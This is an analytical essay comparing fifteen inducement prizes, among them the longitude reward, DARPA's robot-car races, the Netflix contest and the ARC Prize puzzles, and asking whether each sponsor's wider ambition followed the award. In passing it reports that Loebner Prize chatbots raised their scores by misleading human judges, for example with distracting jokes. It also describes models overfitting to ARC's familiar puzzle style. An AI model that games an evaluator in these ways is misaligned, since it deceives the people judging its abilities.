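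The target may never have been a serious forecast. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), on Military.com, says nobody expected it to be met literally when Senator John Warner first called for it. The target also did not match the races very well. The law referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology," so a vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted, but DARPA's rules required one that drove itself. The races did not test whether a vehicle could carry a weapon, survive an attack or fit the Army's budget, so a team could win all three races without bringing a robot tank much closer. Judged by the ambition DARPA cited beforehand, the races belong with the prizes that fell short.

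Driverless vehicles did much better in civilian use. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Boss team, and Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's entry in the 2007 race. Dolgov later became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project. David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, entered the first race and later built a spinning sensor that scanned its surroundings with 64 lasers. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried one, as did Google's early cars.

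Researchers had been working on driverless cars long before the races. Carnegie Mellon started in the 1980s, and a German team drove one on motorways in the 1990s. The races brought scattered specialists together in one place, gave them a deadline and helped Google see whom to hire. This is a more modest role than inventing the driverless car, but the evidence for it is strong, because the same people went from the race teams to the taxi company.

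Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after the last race. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In February Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Its chief executive said that month that she expected a million a week before the end of the year, according to Sherwood News' *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week by spring.

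California publishes more detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analysed in November in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the total for July to September was down 3 percent from the previous three months. The company had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Reported collisions, which include any contact, however minor, fell to 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data.

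In those cities, driverless taxis are now in ordinary use. They still need some human help, since Waymo's remote staff assisted a stopped car about four times per 100 rides in California. They are also far from cheap to run. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare for new areas.

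Waymo has survived these costs because its parent company, investors and lenders have funded it. It belongs to Other Bets, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that also includes several smaller businesses. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. That loss was more than 350 times the $5.5 million in prize money that DARPA paid for all three races. Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

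## The ARC Prize: a test of general intelligence that was passed

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made its puzzles harder as entrants caught up, much as DARPA did with its race. On 4 December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed 85 percent on the second version of its test, a mark for which it had once offered $700,000. By then it had already released a third version and was working on a fourth. The puzzles are meant to guide progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the test's inventor had said two years earlier that passing would not amount to AGI.

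### Intelligence as efficient learning

The inventor is François Chollet, a software engineer who set out the theory behind the test in 2019, while he was working at Google. Most AI tests measured skill at a particular task, and Chollet objected that a developer can buy skill with enough practice data. A chess program may beat everyone alive after millions of practice games, but a person who plays decently after fifty has learned far more from each one. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Without its mathematical detail, his measure is a ratio:

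intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + practice)

The full version averages over many tasks and gives more weight to those that differ most from what the system has practised.

To compare people and machines this way, Chollet needed tasks on which both start with roughly the same knowledge. His puzzles use no words or facts, only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a small invented one, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

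```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test
R . .    R . .     . . .    . . .     . . .    . R .     . . .    ? ? ?
. . . →  R . .     . . B →  B B B     . R . →  . R .     B . . →  ? ? ?
. . .    R . .     . . .    . . .     B . .    B R B     . . R    ? ? ?
```

A red cell fills its column and a blue cell fills its row. The third example also shows that red covers blue where the lines cross. In the test grid, red therefore fills the right-hand column and the middle row reads B B R. A solver that overlooked the crossing would write B B B and get no credit, because every cell has to be right. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and that a solver may make two attempts at each.

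People find most of these puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100 percent, but that figure combines the results of many people. A typical person would score lower, so a machine's 91 percent isn't necessarily below human level.

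The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Grid puzzles test only one family of skills, so a perfect score could not establish that a system meets this definition. A low score could be more informative, since it may reveal a skill that people pick up easily and the system doesn't.

### What the prize required

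ARC Prize set these conditions for the $700,000 Grand Prize on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the main ones stayed in place for 2026:

- The system had to solve at least 85 percent of a private set of 120 puzzles.
- It had to run without internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude.
- It had to finish within 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics chips. One run covered the private puzzles and 120 others that the foundation used for its public leaderboard.
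- The team had to publish its code and methods for anyone to use, before it learned its private score.

The private puzzles kept teams from tailoring their systems to the leaderboard, as the secret scores had in the Netflix contest. The foundation valued the computing for each run at about $50, or roughly 20 cents for each of the 240 puzzles.

The computing limit stands in for the efficiency in Chollet's definition, but it covers only the run itself. The rules did not limit how much data a team trained its system on beforehand or how many practice puzzles the system saw. Practice is half of the denominator in Chollet's ratio, so a system that has trained on millions of puzzles can win while doing poorly on the quantity the test is supposed to measure.

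In 2025 a team had to reach 85 percent to win any of the Grand Prize. The foundation dropped this requirement for 2026, the last year it planned to use ARC-AGI-2 in a contest. At the launch, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised $425,000 to the top score, even if below 85 percent, provided the team met conditions such as publishing its code. ARC Prize later divided the money differently, with $75,000 for the top score and a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. Under both versions only a separate bonus depended on reaching 85 percent, so a team could win the 2026 Grand Prize without passing.

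### From 20 percent to 91

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | 20% |
| Early 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best system to date | about 34% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI, in the contest | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, outside the contest | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% |

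*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper, reports that developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score rose by only 14 percentage points. This was good evidence for Chollet's view that skill gained from data is different from the ability to learn something new.

In December 2024, ARC Prize called the lack of a winner in that year's contest strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist." Later that month OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent when it used far more computing. The contest had shown only that nobody could reach such scores offline, on a small budget, with code they were willing to publish. Chollet called o3 a real advance but wrote that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still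 failed some very easy puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in March 2025. NVARC won that year's contest with a score of 24 percent, at 20 cents a puzzle, and ARC Prize did not award the Grand Prize. By March 2026, commercial models had effectively saturated both versions outside the contest. The Decoder attributes this largely to the software that developers had built around the models.

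In the 2026 contest, Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, or roughly 110 out of 120. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the four teams that passed 85 percent shared the $150,000 bonus. The rules promised the bonus to the first eligible solution but let the foundation issue more or fewer awards. Faisal puts Chen's total at roughly $450,000 from the score and paper prizes, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

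Earlier results had shown that a machine could solve these puzzles, but Chen's win showed that one could do so offline, for about 20 cents each, with code that anyone can use. This is close to what the foundation said it wanted. ARC Prize says its primary mission is to speed up progress toward open AGI by making leading solutions freely available, and it also wants more researchers to try new ideas. The two 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams and 708 papers, up from 1,455 teams and 90 papers in the single 2025 contest.

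### How contest systems solve the puzzles

Faisal credits the gains of 2026 to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. A system that reasons symbolically writes a puzzle's rule in an exact form, such as a short computer program, which it can check by running it on the examples. A system that adapts at test time adjusts itself to each new puzzle instead of relying only on its earlier training.

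NVARC, the 2025 winner, converts the grids to text and relies on adapting a small language model to each puzzle. Its makers had trained the model on 3.26 million practice samples. During the contest, the model trains again briefly on each puzzle's examples before it writes an answer. NVARC follows a design that generates several candidate answers and prefers those that still look likely when the whole puzzle is rotated or reflected.

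Nguyen and Trinh, of a university in Hanoi, describe how they got larger models to run within the limits. One of their models produced about 490 tokens (short pieces of text) a second on the contest's chips, or 21 million in twelve hours. Divided among about 340 test grids, that was some 62,000 tokens each, enough for one long attempt but not two. So after the long attempt, their system had the model write a Python program and ran it on the examples. A program that reproduced them all was usually right and could serve as the second answer, though some such programs still fail the test.

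Their best entry used a model with 125 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model consists of many small networks called experts, only a few of which work on any one token. It took up so much memory that the system could process only a few puzzles at a time. Nguyen and Trinh removed 216 of the 512 experts in each layer, chosen partly by checking which ones the model used least on ARC's training puzzles. This and other memory savings let the system work on 3.6 times as much text at once. The entry scored 56.67 percent on the leaderboard puzzles.

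MacCready had also removed whatever Kremer's course didn't require, and a model cut down to suit grid puzzles may well be worse at other things. The foundation itself calls contest entries "purpose-built" (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). But the comparison with the Gossamer Condor is limited, because Nguyen and Trinh started with general-purpose reasoning models. The smaller one, with 27 billion parameters, could already solve 42 percent of the leaderboard puzzles without a time limit. Their work raised its score under the contest's limits from about 27 to 44 percent, so they mostly made an existing ability usable within those limits.

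### What small systems can score

Systems with no general ability also score well above zero. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for the simplest program that fits a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5 percent for a system with 48 million parameters, and Faisal mentions one with 76 million, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent. These models are thousands of times smaller than leading chatbots and couldn't write a letter or plan a trip.

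A score of 35 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. Nobody has shown that a system this narrow can reach 85 percent within the contest's limits, but the early scores are a reason for caution. Some narrow systems also work on other problems, though. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to rediscover equations in physics, biology and business from noisy data.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* uses the puzzles in a way closer to Chollet's theory. He trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, without millions of artificial ones. The model solved 44 percent of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC and 7 percent in the second. He thinks ARC still leaves room for progress as a test of learning from little data, even though large models had long since scored much higher on it.

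Larger models can also be too familiar with the test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a new kind of overfitting, in which a model has seen so much material about ARC that it does better on ARC's style of puzzle than on equally new problems elsewhere. The evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose written reasoning referred to the correct ARC colours even though the foundation gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't tell them that the numbers stand for colours. The model had apparently learned ARC's conventions in training, though this doesn't mean it had seen the hidden answers. Keeping the puzzles private can't prevent this kind of overfitting when the test's format and typical rules are widely available online.

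Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that familiarity with the style of ARC puzzles helps. Training their small model on 95,993 artificial puzzles, generated from 12,000 rules, didn't improve its score, but training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised it from about 29 to 32 percent. The artificial puzzles looked rather different from the real ones, with larger grids and always six colours. However, the real ones may also just be better puzzles.

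Software developers working on ARC face a similar complaint. The company Poetiq built a system that guides a commercial model through writing, running and correcting a program for each puzzle. One critic said this approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer to practical work. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but belongs to a broader system meant for general use. To check that claim, an outsider would have to see the system work on something other than ARC.

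### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games.

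The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A system gets 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so it can score low either because it takes too many actions or because it fails to complete levels. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.51 percent.

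In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 to 7.78 percent. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" given what such models could do in mathematics. Both results could be accurate, since skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at learning an unfamiliar game. If so, the test had found the kind of gap it was designed to find.

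OpenAI suspected the harness, the software that feeds a model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In the foundation's standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep but loses the rest of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that kept the model's reasoning from move to move and another, called compaction, that condensed a long history so the model could keep using it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

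The original score was at least partly a false negative, since the model had abilities that the test failed to detect. Tripling a score that low still leaves most of the gap, but later models closed it. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that kept the model's reasoning and compacted its history. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

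| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more thinking raised the score by 24 points. With the adapter it made almost no difference, because Astra mastered nearly every game even at medium effort. This suggests that Astra could work out the games with either harness, but that the standard one made it spend much of its effort relearning what it had already understood. Astra also took more moves with the standard harness, which is why the lower-scoring runs cost more. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

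### Which harness is fair

The foundation uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. If engineers build their own strategy into a harness, the score partly measures their skill. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), based on an interview with Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, says the third version was meant to remove the hand-crafted help behind earlier AI victories in games such as Go and Dota.

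Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, shows how much a strategy can add. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33 percent with the foundation's harness. Schema also used higher effort to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. The model still had to discover every rule, but people had told it to work like a physicist.

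OpenAI's two settings preserved the model's own work without adding a strategy or any information about the games. Human testers similarly remember the last level without having to write down everything important about it. Customers can use the same settings, so a test without them underestimates what the product can do. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, but the foundation's results for Astra support it.

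The standard harness is biased too, because it favours models that write good notes. In December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness at 81.2 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8 to 97.5 percent.

The foundation is right to publish both figures, since researchers need the standard one to compare how models manage without a company's own memory software. But the foundation's definition of AGI concerns what a system can learn to do, and the adapter's figure is better evidence of that. The standard setup discards most of a model's reasoning after every move, a limitation people don't face when they learn new skills.

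None of these commercial models could enter the contest, which limits hardware and internet access. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a perfect score, which nobody has claimed. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper contest for another improvement to memory. They gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code.

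### Moving the goalposts

With two versions beaten and a third nearly beaten, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal writes that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Since at least March 2026, the foundation had planned to release a new version every year through ARC-AGI-5.

A sceptic could say that when a machine passes a test with AGI in its name, that should be some evidence of AGI. The foundation promised in 2024 to run the prize until someone beat ARC-AGI, then introduced a new ARC-AGI each time someone was about to. If every pass leads to another test, no result can show that AGI has arrived.

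The record mostly supports the foundation. In 2024, before anyone had won the prize, Chollet said that passing the test would not mean AGI had been achieved. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI would exist when nobody could find any more tasks that were easy for humans and hard for AI. By that definition, beating a test closes one gap, and the search for others continues. The foundation also paid the teams that passed ARC-AGI-2 and let their scores stand. The Board of Longitude, by contrast, added conditions to a reward that Harrison had already earned.

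No single score can satisfy a definition of AGI based on searching for gaps. The evidence would have to be that capable people kept looking for a gap and failed to find one. How long each test lasted gives some idea of how that search is going. The first version lasted five years before o3 passed 85 percent. Commercial models had effectively saturated the second within about a year. The third lasted a little over five months before Astra scored 99.9 percent with the adapter.

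These lifetimes are only a rough guide, because the foundation chooses tasks that current models fail. Greg Kamradt, who leads it, recommends looking for problems that people can solve and AI can't, according to AI Engineer. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it guarantees a low starting score whether AI is weak in general or has a few odd gaps. A model that goes from under 1 percent to nearly 100 may have gained just one ability that every game required, such as keeping track of its own reasoning, so the rise doesn't mean it has become a hundred times more intelligent.

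ARC-AGI-4 could change what the foundation is measuring. Ordinary people could do the tasks in earlier versions without training, but many would find it hard to invent something. AI systems have already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If untrained volunteers can pass the new test and the best models can't, it will show another gap of the kind the foundation described in 2025. If most volunteers fail too, the foundation will be holding machines to a higher standard than before, and it will find the charge of moving the goalposts much harder to answer.

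## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares fifteen prizes that were won, of which ARC-AGI-2 is the newest. Each row gives the years the prize was offered and awarded, and the year, if any, when the wider result came into ordinary use. Where the sponsor mainly wanted the feat itself, winning the prize achieved the goal, so there is no lag.

| Prize | Ambition | Criteria | Offered, won | Ambition reached | Lag | How the gap arose |
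|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | A practical way to find longitude at sea | Error under half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies | 1714, 1764 | About 1805 | 40 years | Early watches cost too much |
| Orteig | Encouraging aviators | New York to Paris non-stop | 1919, 1927 | 1927 | None | – |
| Feynman's motor | New ways to make tiny machines | A working motor in a 0.4 mm cube | 1959, 1960 | Late 1990s | Nearly 40 years | Existing tools were enough |
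| Feynman's page | Writing on the nanometre scale | A page shrunk 25,000 times | 1959, 1985 | 1985 | None | – |
| Kremer figure of eight | Human-powered flight | A course around two pylons | 1959, 1977 | 1977 | None | – |
| Kremer Channel | A longer human-powered flight | England to France | 1977, 1979 | 1979 | None | – |
| Human-powered helicopter | Hovering on human power | One minute, reaching 3 metres | 1980, 2013 | 2013 | None | – |
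| Kremer speed | A sport for ordinary people | About a mile in under three minutes | 1983, 1984 | Not reached | 42 years so far | Few people took it up |
| Loebner (annual) | Thinking machines that could do people's work | Best ranking from the judges | 1990, 1991 | Not reached | 35 years so far | Programs misled the judges |
| Refrigerators | Efficient, CFC-free refrigerators in ordinary homes | Best design at least 25% better than the standard | 1992, 1993 | 2001 | 8 years | Too few buyers |
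| Ansari X Prize | Safe, affordable space travel for everyone | Three seats, 100 km, twice in two weeks | 1996, 2004 | Not reached | 22 years so far | Rules left out the fare and most of safety |
| DARPA desert race | One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | 132 miles with no driver | 2003, 2005 | Not reached | 21 years so far | Rules left out cost and military use |
| Netflix | Much better predictions for its customers | Error 10% lower | 2006, 2009 | Only in part | 17 years so far | Rules left out running costs, and the company's needs changed |
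| Automotive X Prize | Viable, very efficient cars | 100 MPGe and a production plan | 2007, 2010 | 2013 | 3 years | Winners never reached mass production |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Open AGI | 85% of hidden puzzles | 2025, 2026 | Not reached | Days so far | Puzzles test one family of skills |

Some of these dates depend on a judgement about what the sponsor wanted. Orteig's stated aim was only to encourage aviators, so it counts as met in 1927, although airliners couldn't regularly fly his route non-stop in both directions until 1956. DARPA cited a target for combat vehicles, so the driverless taxis of 2020 don't count as meeting it.

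Ten of the sponsors wanted more than the feat or technique itself, and four of those wider goals have been met. The winning design didn't become the one people used in any of these four cases. Later watchmakers replaced Harrison's mechanism with a simpler one, and chip-making methods did what McLellan's lathe couldn't. A federal standard spread efficient refrigerators after Whirlpool's sales were disappointing, and Nissan sold the efficient cars.

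### Why the gaps opened

The most common mistake was leaving cost out of the prize terms, which was part of the reason the longitude, spaceflight, combat vehicle and film rating prizes fell short of their goals. An entrant has to succeed only once or twice, often with a backer who doesn't expect the prize money to cover the expenses, but a product has to earn back its cost every time someone uses it.

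Sponsors can include cost in the criteria. In 1856 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered £500 for a steam cultivator that would be "an economical substitute for the plough or the spade." Its judges compared the time and labour the machines required with those of ploughing with horses, according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011).

Safety is harder to test because accidents are rare and prize trials are short. To show with 95 percent confidence that a spaceship crashes on fewer than one flight in 100, a team would need about 300 flights in a row without a crash. No sponsor could require that many flights before paying, so a prize for a dangerous technology will nearly always leave its safety mostly untested.

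Feynman's motor prize is the only one that clearly failed because existing methods could meet its threshold. He could have guarded against this by offering several prizes for successively smaller motors. McLellan would have won the first, and the others would have remained open for someone with a new technique.

An entry built only to win a prize can still meet the sponsor's goal. The Gossamer Condor, the *Spirit of St. Louis* and the Atlas helicopter were nearly useless after they won, but their sponsors had mainly wanted the flights. The Loebner Prize winners didn't meet Loebner's goal, because he wanted thinking machines.

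Misleading the judges mattered only in Loebner's contest, which scored programs on the judges' impressions. A program could raise its score by changing those impressions, for example with a distracting joke, without getting any better. The other sponsors relied mostly on clocks, altimeters, meters or hidden answers.

Weak demand, which a technical trial can't measure, held back the refrigerators, the prize-winning cars and the sport of pedal-powered flying. Challenge Works (2026) summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which prizes work better than patents if the funder knows what an invention is worth and what it will cost to develop. If the funder doesn't know, patents have an advantage because the inventor's income depends on what customers will pay. The sponsors of the refrigerators and cars had to guess how much customers would value efficiency.

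Netflix is the one clear case of a sponsor whose needs changed. Its contest lasted only three years, so keeping a contest short reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. By contrast, sailors still needed to find their longitude after fifty years.

### What might make an ambition follow

A prize should do more good if its feat is a necessary step toward the larger goal. A driverless taxi has to steer itself, so the robot-car races tested an ability it would need. Building a motor by hand, however, was not a necessary step toward making motors with chip-industry methods. Even after a necessary step, the most expensive part of the work may still remain. Suborbital tourism required flying a reusable ship to space, but affordable tickets haven't followed that achievement.

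It should also help if buyers are waiting. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, discuss a proposal for new vaccines by the economist Michael Kremer (not the Henry Kremer of the aircraft prizes). Buyers would commit in advance to purchase a given quantity of any vaccine that met the specifications, so that companies would know they had a market. None of the fifteen sponsors made such a commitment. The utilities came closest, but they paid Whirlpool only when somebody else bought a refrigerator. Virgin Galactic has had hundreds of customers waiting for years, which shows that eager buyers aren't enough if the seller can't deliver.

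Whether engineers could extend the winning design doesn't separate the cases well either. Engineers extended SpaceShipOne into a passenger ship, but the goal behind the prize still went unmet. Later watchmakers didn't extend Harrison's design, but they still made useful chronometers.

Continued funding looks like a more promising explanation for later progress. The Board of Longitude paid for a copy of Harrison's watch and for later improvements. DARPA ran another race after its first winner, and Google then put far more money into civilian driverless cars. But Virgin Galactic's backers have also kept paying for more than twenty years. Funders are more likely to continue when a project is going well, so continued funding may partly result from progress as well as cause it.

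Ten prizes with wider ambitions are too few to settle the matter. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations would have one example or none. Knowing what happened later also makes it hard to judge impartially whether a feat was a necessary step.

The sample is also hand-picked. People remember many of these prizes because the winner did something strange or the result was spectacular, so we can't use the share that fell short to estimate how often prizes in general do. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) warns that several famous examples, including the longitude reward, could be misleading case studies. Khan's survey of larger samples from Britain, France and the United States suggests that prize systems had several disadvantages in design and practice, which may be inherent in rewards set outside a market.

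### A century of agricultural prizes

Brunt and colleagues studied the records of a single sponsor, the Royal Agricultural Society, in bulk rather than choosing famous cases. The Society held 98 shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements in its competitions, and it made 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms.

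Unlike Loebner, the Society could refuse to name a winner. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, but the judges decided none of the entries worked well enough. The following year they gave the medal to an improved machine from the American manufacturer McCormick.

The researchers sorted the inventions into twelve categories, such as ploughs and dairy equipment, and checked whether a category attracted more entries and patents when the Society offered more prizes in it. They also counted patents whose owners paid £50 to renew them after three years, since few people would pay that much to keep a worthless patent.

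From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines in an order it had fixed in 1855. This makes a simple comparison less likely to mislead than if the Society had offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy. The prizes for a particular machine were unlikely to coincide with a burst of invention unless they had helped cause it.

| Outcome | Effect of doubling the prize money | Effect of one more gold medal |
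|---|---|---|
| Entries, 1839–1939 | 7% more | 53% more |
| Entries, 1856–1872 | 12% more | 144% more |
| Patents, 1839–1939 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Patents, 1856–1872 | Under 1% more | 12–16% more |
| Renewed patents, 1856–1872 | No clear effect | 23% more |

The evidence that prizes attract entrants is fairly strong, but the evidence that they produce inventions is weaker because it comes from only 17 years of a century-long record. The Society offered only 16 gold medals over the years studied, so the large percentages for medals depend on very few events. It also tended to offer gold medals and money together, and some of the medal effects become too uncertain to rely on once the researchers account for the money.

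The number of cash prizes mattered more to entrants than their size. The average prize was worth only about a third of the price of one winning machine. Brunt and colleagues think inventors mainly wanted the Society's approval, which they could use in advertising. This fits what entrants in the car contest told Murray's team.

Prizes could also have drawn inventors away from other useful work. The 2011 working paper found no sign that inventors switched categories to follow the prizes, and concluded that redirected effort couldn't explain the increase in patents. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), more cautiously attributes part of the increase to redirection. Some inventors may have delayed a machine until its year in the rotation, or patented it only because they were about to show it to competitors.

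Even if the results are right, they cover only entries and patents, not whether the Society achieved its wider aims. Its harvesting prizes were partly meant to close the gap between English reaping machines and the much better American ones. When McCormick won in 1878, English farmers could see a machine that worked, but the award was little evidence that English manufacturers had caught up.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, found that people who invented something commercially valuable typically patented it and bypassed the prizes. The society contributed to this by initially refusing to reward patented inventions. The Royal Agricultural Society accepted them, which may be one reason its prizes look more effective.

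### Using prize dates to estimate how long technology takes

Someone forecasting when a long-sought technology will arrive might look up how long earlier prizes took to win. The median time from offer to award for the fifteen prizes in the first table was about three years.

The typical wait for the ambitions to be met is harder to calculate because six of them, counting Netflix's, remain unmet. The median without those six is 18 years, but they may turn out to be the slowest cases. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, includes them by counting each as still waiting when its record ends.

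Two years after the offers, all 15 ambitions were still in the count when the Channel flight fulfilled one of them. That left 14/15, or 93 percent, unmet. ARC-AGI-2's record runs out at about the same point, which leaves 13 in the count when efficient cars arrived after six years. The unmet share then falls to 93 × 12/13, or 86 percent. The calculation continues in the same way:

| Years after the offer | Ambition reached | Number still in the count | Share unmet afterwards |
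|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Channel flight | 15 | 93% |
| 6 | Efficient cars | 13 | 86% |
| 8 | Encouraging aviators | 12 | 79% |
| 9 | Efficient refrigerators | 11 | 72% |
| 18 | Human-powered flight | 10 | 65% |
| 26 | Nanometre-scale writing | 7 | 55% |
| 33 | Human-powered hovering | 5 | 44% |

The share of prizes whose goal is still unmet first drops below half at 33 years, so the median wait for the goal is about eleven times the median wait for the award. The number of prizes still counted sometimes falls by more than one because the records for Netflix, combat vehicles and spaceflight end at 20, 23 and 30 years.

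The figure of 33 years is very rough. Counting driverless taxis as meeting DARPA's ambition would lower it to 26, while requiring regular non-stop airliners for Orteig's would raise it to 37. If we leave out the five prizes whose sponsors mainly wanted the feat or technique itself, slightly more than half of the remaining ambitions are still unmet after 39 years. The next to be met, longitude, took about 90 years, so a median for this group would depend on that single case. The method also assumes that the unmet ambitions could still be met, which is doubtful for Netflix's because the company has dropped star ratings. But under any of these choices, the wait for the ambition is many times longer than the wait for the award.

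The wait for awards is also short partly because sponsors choose tasks that can be won soon. Diamandis aims for a win within three to eight years, and Loebner promised a winner every year. The wait also leaves out the time before anyone offered money. People had wanted to fly under their own power for centuries before a sponsor offered a prize for it in 1959.

Lists of winners distort the record further by leaving out prizes that nobody has won. The median wait for an award rises from three years to about eight if we include seven of these: Bigelow's orbital prize, Loebner's silver and gold medals, the three Kremer prizes that are still open, and the Archon Genomics X Prize for reading human DNA.

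The Archon prize is an awkward case because the technology advanced rapidly although nobody won. XPRIZE launched it in 2006, offering $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in 30 days. XPRIZE gives the limits as $10,000 per genome and one error per million base pairs of DNA. The organization says the industry had already beaten those limits by 2013, so it cancelled the contest "rather than shift the goalposts."

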